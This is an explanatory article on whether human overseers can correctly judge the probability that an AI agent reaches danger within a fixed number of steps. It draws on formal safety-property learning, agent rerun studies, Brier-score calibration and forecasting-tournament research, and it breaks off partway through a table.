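# Can human overseers judge the probability that an AI system will fail within a set number of steps?

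## The question and its terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, steering a car or moving goods around a warehouse. Some methods for making agents safe rely on a person to look at the agent's current situation and judge whether it is heading for danger. This person is forecasting what a system that acts partly at random will do over a limited period. The methods treat these forecasts as correct. Whether people can make correct forecasts of this kind is an empirical question, and most of the relevant research comes from fields such as weather forecasting and medicine.

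### The labelling task

Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022) define this judgement precisely in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*. A domain expert receives a set of system states, a number of steps k and a probability threshold α. She labels a state dangerous if she believes that the system, starting there, has a probability of at least α of acting in a way that leads to danger within k steps. Otherwise she labels it safe. The program Learn-pCTL then searches for a general rule that fits her labels, so that the system can avoid dangerous states she never saw.

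The scheme is attractive because nobody has to write the safety rule by hand. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, call hand-written specifications error-prone and time-consuming. Having a language model write them has not solved the problem. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs) and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. An expert who labels states "dangerous" or "safe" avoids that translation, but must instead judge a probability for every state.

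The overseer is the person who gives the answers, and a label is her answer for one state. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In a warehouse, it describes which container stands on which; for a software agent, it describes the files, the open programs and the conversation so far. A step is one action by the system. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. It may involve chance, so the same system in the same state can act differently on different occasions. The horizon, k, is the number of future steps the question covers. The threshold, α, is the failure probability at or above which a state counts as dangerous.

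### The formula and a worked example

Rens and colleagues work in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for statements about what a random process will do. In this notation the overseer's question becomes

P≥α[F≤k danger]

which means: the probability that the system reaches danger within k steps is at least α. The letter F stands for "finally". It requires danger at only one point within the k steps, even if the system recovers afterwards. Its companion G, for "globally", requires that something hold at every point. The whole formula is either true or false of a state, and a correct label is "dangerous" where it is true and "safe" where it is false.

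The notation also has a numerical form, P=?[F≤k danger]. According to *The P operator*, a manual page for PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities, this form returns the probability itself instead of a yes or no. An overseer has to form some idea of this bounded-horizon probability, explicitly or not, before she can compare it with α.

Suppose an agent has a per-step risk of 1%, meaning that at each step it has a 1% chance of reaching danger, given that it has not already done so. The probability that it stays out of danger for k steps is 0.99^k, so the bounded-horizon probability is 1 − 0.99^k.

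| Horizon k | Chance of no danger | Chance of danger | Label at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | safe |
| 5 | 95.1% | 4.9% | safe |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | safe |
| 11 | 89.5% | 10.5% | dangerous |
| 20 | 81.8% | 18.2% | dangerous |

The same agent in the same state is labelled safe over 5 steps and dangerous over 20, with the label changing at k = 11. If the per-step risk r is constant, the label changes at the first whole number of steps at or above ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − r), which here is 10.48. With a threshold of 20% it would change at step 23, and with a threshold of 90% at step 230. If the risk varies from step to step, the probability of failure within k steps is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₖ). An overseer who judges each risk correctly can still give the wrong label by combining them incorrectly.

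The horizon must be finite for an agent like this one. If the agent runs forever with a 1% chance of reaching danger at each step, it is certain to reach danger eventually, so the state counts as dangerous at every threshold.

The threshold for an acceptable probability of failure matters just as much. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, describe an agent that crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe. At each step, it has a 20% chance of moving at random instead of following its decision. Under the policy that earns the most reward, it has a 24.6% probability of entering the unsafe region within 64 steps. This policy would meet a threshold of 25% but not one of 20%. Zhou and Li point out that the threshold may be set or revised after the agent has learned its policy, so the verdict on a policy can change even if the agent's behaviour does not. Their example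 also shows that a record of successes may reveal little about the risk of failure. They gave a learning program 10,000 demonstrations of this policy, all of which had reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. The program learned nothing about the unsafe region, and its own policy entered that region with probability 82.6%.

With enough data, a computer can estimate the probability of failure without asking people to estimate it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor that does this for LLM agents. Domain experts define which states are unsafe, and the monitor's model is built by counting how often the agent moved from one type of state to another in recorded runs. In a household illustration, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off went on to turn it on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or 16.85%. The monitor uses these frequencies to compute the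 chance that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. In driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a setting that raised no false alarms. However, the method needs recorded runs, which may not exist for a new system or an unfamiliar situation. Dantas and colleagues also found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons.

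### Known and unknown policies

The probability of danger depends on what the system will do, so the question has a single answer only for a given policy. In Rens and colleagues' account, an expert who knows the policy labels each state with respect to it, like an examiner assessing one driver. Without that knowledge, the expert considers what could happen under some policy, as she would when writing guidelines for all drivers.

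When the policy is unknown, Rens and colleagues count a formula as true of a state if at least one policy makes it true. PRISM is stricter and requires every policy to make it true. The two conventions can give opposite results. For example, a robot at the top of a staircase can either drive over the edge, which is certain to lead to danger, or stay where it is, which is certain to avoid it. "Danger with probability at least 0.9" and "no danger with probability at least 0.9" are both true of this state under the first convention and both false under PRISM's.

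The at-least-one convention is cautious when the formula describes danger and lenient when it describes safety. Rens and colleagues expect the expert to be more cautious when she does not know the policy, but the formulas their program learns describe safe situations. A state therefore counts as safe if some way of acting would lead to a good result, whether or not the system acts that way.

An overseer of a particular AI system faces the known-policy question, because the system has a policy and the correct label depends on it. She may still be unable to say what that policy is. Wang and colleagues describe an LLM agent's policy as implicit and dependent on the interaction history, so she has to predict the agent's behaviour before she can estimate the probability of failure. Rens and colleagues give an algorithm for the known-policy case but report no experiments with it.

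### From labels to a rule

Learn-pCTL starts from the most general formula possible and makes it more specific through small changes, such as adding a condition, naming a particular object or replacing F with G. A second program finds the states where each candidate formula is true. Learn-pCTL keeps a candidate only if it is true of every example labelled "safe" and of no example labelled "dangerous". Roy and colleagues apply the same all-or-nothing test, but their examples are models of a system's whole behaviour rather than single states, and their program finds the probability thresholds itself.

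This test allows no labeling mistakes. Even if a formula is true of all the safe states and false of all the dangerous ones, the program discards it if a single safe state is labeled dangerous or a single dangerous state is labeled safe. If an overseer gets each label right with probability 95%, and her errors are independent, she has only a 44% chance of labeling sixteen examples without a mistake. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 85%. Methods that tolerate some wrong labels exist for related logics, but Learn-pCTL is not one of them.

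Rens and colleagues tested the program on a simulated chemical warehouse with six objects, which are containers of water, containers of rubidium (which explodes on contact with water), and separators. An attempt to move an object succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise has no effect. The formula to be learned was true of a state if, with probability at least 0.9 (the threshold), a rubidium container would stand on a separator on top of a water container within three steps (the horizon). The formula describes a safe arrangement rather than a danger. A state two moves short of the arrangement satisfies the formula, because at least two of three attempts succeed with probability 97.2%. A state three moves short does not, because all three attempts must succeed, which has a probability of 72.9%.

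The program received four or eight safe examples and zero, four or eight dangerous ones, and it found the target formula in all six combinations. Rens and colleagues generated the examples at random and used the target formula, rather than a person, to label them, so every label was correct. They call the experiments proof-of-concept demonstrations and conclude that the program learns meaningful properties "when examples are properly labeled". The experiments show that correct labels are enough to recover the rule in a small artificial domain, but they provide no evidence about how often an expert would label examples correctly.

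A further experiment illustrates what can happen when no formula fits the examples. A state was safe if two rubidium containers touched or two water containers touched, a rule the program could not express because its language has no "or". Given four safe examples and no dangerous ones, it returned formulas that ranged from fairly informative to nearly empty, such as one meaning only that some object would come to stand on another. Given eight safe examples and four or eight dangerous ones, it returned nothing. The labels here were correct and the language was too limited, but wrong labels can also leave the program with no formula that fits. The empty result then warns the user that something is wrong, but the user gets no such warning if a formula happens to fit the wrong labels.

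### A trap in the wording

With α = 0.9, the overseer is instructed to label a state dangerous if the chance of danger is at least 90%. A state with an 89% chance of danger therefore counts as "safe". Few people would use the word that way, and an overseer who uses it in its ordinary sense will not be following the instruction.

"Danger with probability at least 0.9" and "safe with probability at least 0.9" are not opposites, because a state whose chance of danger is strictly between 10% and 90% fits neither description. The agent with a per-step risk of 1% is in this gap at a horizon of 20 steps, when its chance of danger is 18.2%. The opposite of "danger with probability at least 0.9" is "danger with probability below 0.9", or equivalently "no danger with probability above 0.1".

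Other researchers state the requirement in terms of safety. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) accept a state if the system, under a fixed policy, stays safe for n steps with probability at least 1 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the chance of danger can be at most 10%. This matches the overseer's question with α = 0.1, not α = 0.9, except when a state's chance of danger is exactly 10%.

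Rens and colleagues use the same threshold, α, for two different probabilities. Their expert applies it to the chance of danger, while their target formula applies it to the chance of a safe arrangement. These two rules can conflict. For example, α might be 0.9 and a state might have a 50% chance of danger and a 50% chance of a safe arrangement, where one or the other must come about. An expert who follows the instruction labels the state safe because the chance of danger is below 90%. The formula classes it as dangerous because the chance of a safe arrangement is also below 90%. This conflict could not appear in the experiments, where the formula supplied the labels. With human experts, it would produce wrong labels even if every probability estimate were perfect.

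### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

One run of the system cannot show whether a label was right. A state with an 18.2% chance of danger is correctly labeled "dangerous" at α = 10%, even though about nine in eleven runs from it end well. To check the label directly, someone has to restart the system from the same saved state many times and count the failures. If an overseer has given probabilities for many different states, researchers can also compare them with the outcomes, using measures from forecasting and medical statistics.

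The base rate is the proportion of cases in which the event occurs. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events to which a calibrated judge gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases in which the event happens than to those in which it doesn't. A judge can have either calibration or discrimination without the other, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note for statistical models in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

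The Brier score combines them. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts, so that forecasters would have no reason to state anything but their real opinion. Brier's version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as those of the version commonly used today.

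Two overseers might judge the same ten states, two of which lead to danger. Overseer A knows only the base rate and says 20% every time, so she has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.16. Overseer B says 60% for the two states that lead to danger and 40% for the other eight. Her discrimination is perfect, but her calibration is poor, because danger followed every time she said 60% and never when she said 40%. Each of her errors is 0.4, so her score is also 0.16.

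The two overseers have equal scores but opposite faults. Statisticians split the score into parts to show such differences. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives the standard formula, which is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution is the credit for telling cases apart, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Uncertainty is 0.16 for both overseers. A's reliability and resolution are both 0, while B's are both 0.16.

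The difference matters for labels because a label depends on which side of α the probability falls. With a threshold of 50%, A labels all ten states safe, while B labels only the two that led to danger as dangerous. With a threshold of 30%, A still labels all ten safe, but B labels all ten dangerous. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% when deciding on more extensive surgery. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would not change the order of the patients or the usual measure of discrimination, but it would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold.

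## Checking an overseer's answer against reruns of the system

One outcome cannot show whether a label was right, because even a state correctly labelled safe at α = 10% sometimes leads to danger. Forecasters of other one-off events have the same problem. According to *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper on what algorithmic risk scores mean, one cannot even tell from outcomes alone whether the underlying probabilities were all 0 or 1 or lay in between.

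Engineers can often rerun a software agent many times from a saved state. The proportion of reruns that reach danger within k steps estimates the bounded-horizon probability, and comparing this estimate with α gives the correct label, up to sampling error.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) shows that the outcome of a single run can be misleading. Canale and Soulis recorded agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, then restarted each run five times from an early point. Of 65 runs that had succeeded, 24 succeeded in fewer than four of the five restarts. Of 78 runs that had failed, 16 succeeded in two or more, although the agents had failed each of those tasks in at least two of three separate attempts.

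### How many reruns a label needs

If a state's chance of danger is p, the chance that n independent reruns all avoid danger is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a chance of α or more with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a state exactly at the threshold would give a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

| Threshold α | Clean reruns needed, 95% confidence | Clean reruns needed, 99% confidence |
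|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Drug-safety researchers use the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a side effect has not appeared in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels.

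These numbers are minimums because they assume that no rerun fails. With α = 10%, one failure raises the requirement from 29 reruns to 46, and two failures raise it to 61. Showing with 95% confidence that a state is dangerous, with a chance of failure above 10%, takes at least seven failures in 29 reruns. One to six failures leave the label unresolved.

The closer a state's chance of danger is to the threshold, the more reruns are needed to check its label. For the agent with an 18.2% chance of danger within 20 steps, 29 reruns would confirm the label "dangerous" at α = 10% only about 27% of the time, and 100 reruns would confirm it about 75% of the time. For a state with a 5% chance of danger, where "safe" is the correct label, 29 reruns would produce no failures only 23% of the time.

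The formula also assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as the simple approach in reliability testing. This assumption holds for reruns of an unchanged system from one saved state, but not for single runs from 29 different states. If all 29 runs end well, the average risk across those states is probably low, but one of them could still have had a 50% chance of danger.

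### Restoring the state and the system

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the state the overseer judged. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a benchmark in which an agent's tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed rule chose the actions, so no language model added variation. The restored copies were identical according to a digital fingerprint of their contents, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots had left out the random-number generator's position. After that was restored too, every run matched.

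Reruns used to estimate a probability should differ from one another in the way that the system's behaviour really varies, but they don't need to repeat the original run exactly. In the same experiment, five copies restored with the same random seed agreed with each other in all 24 states, even where all five differed from the original run, so they should be counted as one observation rather than five.

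Parts of the state may also lie outside the saved copy. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes saving a whole running environment, including the browser's memory. A restored copy may pass the paper's checks and later behave differently from the original if external services are involved.

The reruns must also use the same system that the overseer judged. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied failed runs in a simulated household and asked which single change of action would most improve the agent's chance of success. When they chose the change using five reruns of the agent per candidate, its success rate rose by 0.82 on average. Choosing with reruns of a larger model lost 0.25 of that gain, and choosing with reruns of a retrained version of the same agent lost 0.55 to 0.60. The best change depends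 on the agent's chance of success from a given state, and so does a label, so reruns of an updated system are weak evidence about labels for the old one.

### Labels compared with reruns

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used reruns to examine labels from language models and from a person. Their central quantity is the prefix value:

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, π, B − t steps left)

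Here hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, π is the agent's policy and B is the total number of steps allowed, which was 100. 1 − V(hₜ) is the probability of failure, meaning that the agent does not solve its task in the remaining B − t steps.

The tasks were 150 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests decide whether a solution works. An agent built on an open 27-billion-parameter model attempted each problem eight times. It solved 77 on all eight attempts and 28 on none. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 problems that the agent solved two to six times, where failure was not inevitable.

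To rebuild a state, they started a fresh copy of the software environment and reran the recorded commands in order. After each step they compared the output and the changed files with the record, and discarded the run at the first mismatch. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. Most of the other 24 printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. After replacements, 47 failed runs remained.

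Each rerun started from a rebuilt state and gave the agent the recorded messages up to that point, a new random seed and the remaining steps. Shen and colleagues began with eight reruns each from the start of the run, every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between, with up to 32 reruns on each side of the largest fall. They also added reruns around the steps the models had labelled. They did an average of 331 reruns per failed run, or 15,576 in total.

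Estimates from eight reruns are rough. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that such a success rate is a noisy count and should not be treated as the true probability. When Shen and colleagues repeated the eight reruns at 30 points, the two estimates were equal at 21, but at 15 of those 21 neither set had any successes. The largest difference between the two estimates was three successes in eight.

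The reruns gave two reference points for each failed run. The decisive step is the one where the chance of success fell the most. The point of no return is the earliest step at which, based on the reruns, that chance was below 15% with 95% confidence. An overseer asked about task failure with α = 85% should label the state dangerous from that step onward.

Four language models then read each complete run and named the earliest mistake, or answered that there was none. A person with a software-engineering background did the same for 30 of the failed runs, without seeing the outcomes, the reruns or the models' answers.

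| Answer on a failed run | Four models, 47 runs | One person, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 26 | 7 |
| Before the decisive step | 67 | 3 |
| At the decisive step | 7 | 2 |
| After it, but not past the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| Past the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| Total | 188 | 30 |

The models named the decisive step in 7 of 188 answers. In a second experiment, with a weaker agent and 60 failed runs, they did so in 14 of 240. However, the reruns locate this step poorly, recovering it exactly only 28% of the time when Shen and colleagues simulated the procedure. In 30 of the first experiment's 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so no single step was clearly decisive.

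A more direct comparison avoids this difficulty by using only the labelled step. The models had named 95 different steps, and at 64 of them the measured chance of success did not fall. With as few as 16 reruns on each side of a step, the test could miss a small fall, but the result shows that most labels did not mark a large drop in the agent's chance of success.

The person was more careful than the newest models about marking mistakes in successful runs. Shen and colleagues had included 10 such runs, and the person marked a mistake in 1 of them, while two of the models did so in 8. A successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later corrects, so a mark is not always an error. On the failed runs, the person was little better than the models at finding where the chance of success fell. Of the person's 23 labels, 10 came after the run was already lost. Only 10 of the labelled steps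 had reruns on both sides, and at 5 of those the chance of success did not fall.

One run shows how such a late label can arise. The agent was repairing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. When rerun from the end of step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. At step 6 it wrongly decided that the bug was in a different part of the code and searched there. It succeeded in none of the 32 reruns from after that step. Three of the models marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the person marked step 20. An overseer looking at the state after step 6 would have seen an ordinary, harmless search command, although the run was already very likely to fail.

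This is among the closest available evidence on whether people can judge risk from an agent's record, but it is far from a test of the overseer's task. A single annotator labelled each run after reading it to the end, whereas an overseer has to judge a state before knowing what follows. The bad outcome was an unsolved software problem, which may be harder or easier to predict than a deleted database. Most importantly, the annotator was asked about mistakes rather than the probability of success. Marking step 20 as the first mistake does not imply that success was likely at step 19, and the annotator might have given a good estimate if asked for one.

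Liao and Liang made a second comparison between a human reader and reruns. One of them, who was new to the simulated household, read 60 failed runs and chose the change of action they judged most likely to help in each. These choices raised the agent's success rate by 0.34, which was more than random choices did (0.12) but less than half the gain from choices based on the agent's own reruns (0.82). The reader reported having too little information in 44 of the 60 cases. This comparison again relied on a single person.

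Human labels have done better in mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained to assess the steps of a solution. The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, despite having the least training data, and the one trained on success rates from reruns was worst. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight complete solutions. A solution can reach the correct answer despite an erroneous step, or fail after a valid one. Human labels can therefore be good evidence of errors but poor evidence of the chance of success, which is what an overseer of an AI system has to judge.

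Agreement with existing labels also doesn't show that a judge can find the cause of a failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step of a run, without reading any of it, matched 67% to 96% of the labels in the collections they examined. In their own collection of 596 failures, replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal.

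### Checks that need no reruns

An overseer's answers can contradict each other, which reveals some errors without running the system. A run that reaches danger within 5 steps has also reached it within 10, so the probability of reaching danger cannot fall as the horizon grows. A probability of at least 20% is also at least 10%. So a state labelled dangerous at horizon k and threshold α must also be labelled dangerous at every longer horizon and every lower threshold.

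The table below gives one overseer's answers about a single state. They break the rule twice.

| Horizon k | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | **dangerous** | safe |
| 10 | dangerous | safe | safe |
| 20 | dangerous | dangerous | safe |

She says that the chance of danger within 5 steps is at least 10%, but also that it is below 5% and that the chance within 10 steps is below 10%. The first answer contradicts the other two. Changing the answer in bold to "safe" removes both conflicts and makes the table correct for the agent with a per-step risk of 1%. The contradictions alone do not prove that this answer is the wrong one, since changing the other two would also make the table consistent.

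An overseer who answered at random would pass this check about 4% of the time, because only 20 of the 512 possible patterns of nine yes-or-no answers obey the rule. But an overseer who knows nothing about the system can pass by answering "safe" all nine times, since that pattern obeys the rule. For this agent, three of those answers would be wrong.

The rule for horizons holds when the question counts danger at any point, even if the system recovers. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a method for predicting when agents will break safety rules, builds this into its model by treating a violation as a state the agent can never leave. The rule does not hold for failure as Shen and colleagues define it, which is ending with the task unsolved. An agent with more steps has more time to finish, so its chance of failing in this sense should fall as the horizon grows.

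Answers about different states also constrain each other. The chance of danger within k steps is the average of the chances within k − 1 steps over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

pₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

where the chance is 1 for any state that is already dangerous. If an overseer labels every possible next state safe at (k − 1, α), she must label the present state safe at (k, α). If she labels them all dangerous, the present state is dangerous too.

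The same equation can be used to check numerical estimates. Over many runs with a fixed deadline, correct probabilities rise in some runs and fall in others, but their average stays the same. If an overseer's estimates climb on average from the first step to the last, they must have started too low or finished too high. The check requires a representative sample of runs, because even correct estimates would climb in a sample made up only of failures, like that of Shen and colleagues.

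### Where reruns are impossible

Rerunning a system can repeat the harm being measured. An agent that has sent a payment may send it again if restarted from an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that a restored agent words its requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any way to roll back. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, avoids the problem by keeping agents in a sandbox, where their actions cannot change anything outside. However, reruns in a sandbox measure the risk in the real setting only as far as the sandbox resembles it.

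When failures are rare, checking an overseer's answer takes too many reruns to be practical. Showing with 95% confidence that a state's chance of leading to failure is below one in a million takes about three million reruns without a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to bound the risk for the system as a whole. Testers run the system on randomly drawn inputs and track an upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure not seen before. They stop once the bound drops below a chosen threshold. The bound applies to the whole range of inputs, so it cannot confirm an overseer's label for one state.

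A system in use cannot be rerun from an earlier state, because nobody can restore the customers, traffic or markets around it. Each state therefore yields at most one outcome, and none if the overseer stops the system as soon as she sees danger. The remaining option is to compare many judgements with many outcomes. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes this approach for weather forecasts, which are judged against what happened over many days, without assuming that a "true probability" exists for any one day. An overseer would similarly give probabilities for many states, which can then be checked for calibration and discrimination. A label without a probability is less informative. A group of states labelled safe at α = 10% should lead to danger less than 10% of the time, but a low rate for the group could hide a few states well above the threshold.

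*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves that when two sets of forecasts differ substantially, data can show that at least one of them is wrong and can be used to improve it. Suppose one overseer gives a 30% chance of danger to each of 100 states, and another gives the same states 5%. The first expects about 30 cases of danger and the second about 5. One run from each state is enough to check them, because the count cannot be close to both numbers.

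## How well people's probabilities match outcomes

Meteorologists have compared forecasts with outcomes for more than a century. Like an overseer, a rain forecaster judges how likely something is to happen within a fixed period, and anyone can see afterward whether it happened. Experienced rain forecasters and some forecasters of political events are well calibrated. Volunteers in laboratory experiments usually are not, and neither are many physicians. How well calibrated an overseer would be depends on which of these groups' work hers resembles.

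### Weather forecasts

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions for which he had rated his confidence. He was right in 98.5% of the cases he had rated almost certain, 93.8% of those he had rated normal and 78.7% of those he had rated doubtful. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews this work and many later studies in which forecasters stated actual probabilities.

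The largest data set in their review comes from the US Weather Bureau, which collected rain forecasts nationwide from April 1967 to March 1968. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the period immediately after each forecast and 5 points for the third period ahead. Errors of this size would change an overseer's label only for states close to the threshold. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) also concluded from several American programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

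Other groups of weather forecasters have done worse. In 1951 eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overestimated the probability of rain over most of the scale, and Murphy and Winkler later found the same bias in 7,188 forecasts from Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. An overseer who expects blame for missed dangers but not for false alarms has a similar reason to overstate the risk. Murphy thought the Weather Bureau's forecasters did better because they had years of practice with probabilities and were doing their ordinary jobs rather than taking part in an experiment.

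How well calibrated forecasts appear can depend heavily on how the event is defined. In a study in Hartford, Connecticut, forecasters gave probabilities of precipitation for periods of six or twelve hours, but it was unclear whether they meant to count a trace (less than 0.01 inches). Winkler and Murphy therefore scored the forecasts both ways. The six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they did not. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces did not count and too low if they did. An overseer likewise needs an exact definition of danger. If she is unsure whether deleting a temporary file counts, for example, nobody can tell whether her probabilities are right.

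A forecaster can also be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. According to *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination and resolution. They gave rainy and dry days probabilities closer together than they could have been. An overseer with this weakness would put some dangerous states and some safe ones on the same side of the threshold.

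### Forecasting tournaments

Unlike rain, which recurs and has long records, many political events happen only once. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, began a series of tournaments to find out how well people can forecast such events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as prime minister of Italy before 1 January 2012. That date corresponds to the overseer's horizon, the number of steps within which the AI system might fail.

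Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, with or without training. Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed 494,552 of the volunteers' forecasts, made on 344 questions over three years, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017). On average, volunteers gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time.

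| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The training took about an hour, and its benefits lasted all year. It taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where suitable, and beware of overconfidence. The training worked mainly by making people less confident, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. Team members exchanged information and criticised each other's reasons, but they did not have to agree on an answer.

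Errors at the ends of the scale were larger than these averages. Outcomes that forecasters considered 95% likely happened 90% of the time, and outcomes they considered certain happened only 84% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, giving 95% to one outcome means giving 5% to the other, so outcomes given a 5% probability happened about 10% of the time. An overseer who made the same errors would assign a 5% probability of failure to states that are at the threshold of α = 10%, and states she considered completely safe would have a failure probability well above 10%.

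*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) attributes much of the error in forecasts of 100% to people who did not update their forecasts. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. An overseer who judges each state only once cannot correct an early mistake by updating.

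After the first year, Mellers and colleagues also put the 60 top performers, about 2% of the total, into five teams of "superforecasters" to test how well the best forecasters do together. On Brier's original scale, always saying 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.46, only slightly better than that, and the superforecasters scored 0.25. In the last week, the scores were 0.26 and 0.07.

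*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, so luck does not explain their success. It is harder to say how much talent contributed, because they also had talented teammates and worked unusually hard, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for people in ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) links accuracy to traits such as intelligence and open-mindedness. Moore and colleagues, however, found that people's ratings of their own expertise had little to do with their accuracy or calibration. An organisation that needs overseers should therefore look at candidates' forecasting records rather than ask them how expert they are.

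A sound forecast can still score very badly on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters began at around 20%, the usual frequency of such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. Lowering the estimate was reasonable because less time remained, just as an overseer should usually lower her estimate of the probability of failure when fewer steps remain.

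The tournament was easier than an overseer's work in that forecasters could skip questions, and the scoring encouraged them to answer only where they expected to beat the others, whereas an overseer has to label every state she receives. But IARPA also left out events whose chance of happening seemed to be below 10% or above 90% because it considered them too easy, which made the tournament harder. The tournament therefore provides less evidence about these events, which matter most to an overseer with a low threshold.

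### Fine distinctions between probabilities

With α = 10%, an overseer has to tell a 5% chance of danger from a 15% chance. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined whether people can make such distinctions. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the probability scale into two, three or seven equal categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, forecasts of 10% and 30% both became about 17%. If the differences within a category were only noise, this rounding should not have made the forecasts less accurate.

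It did make them less accurate, as the average increases in the Brier score show:

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
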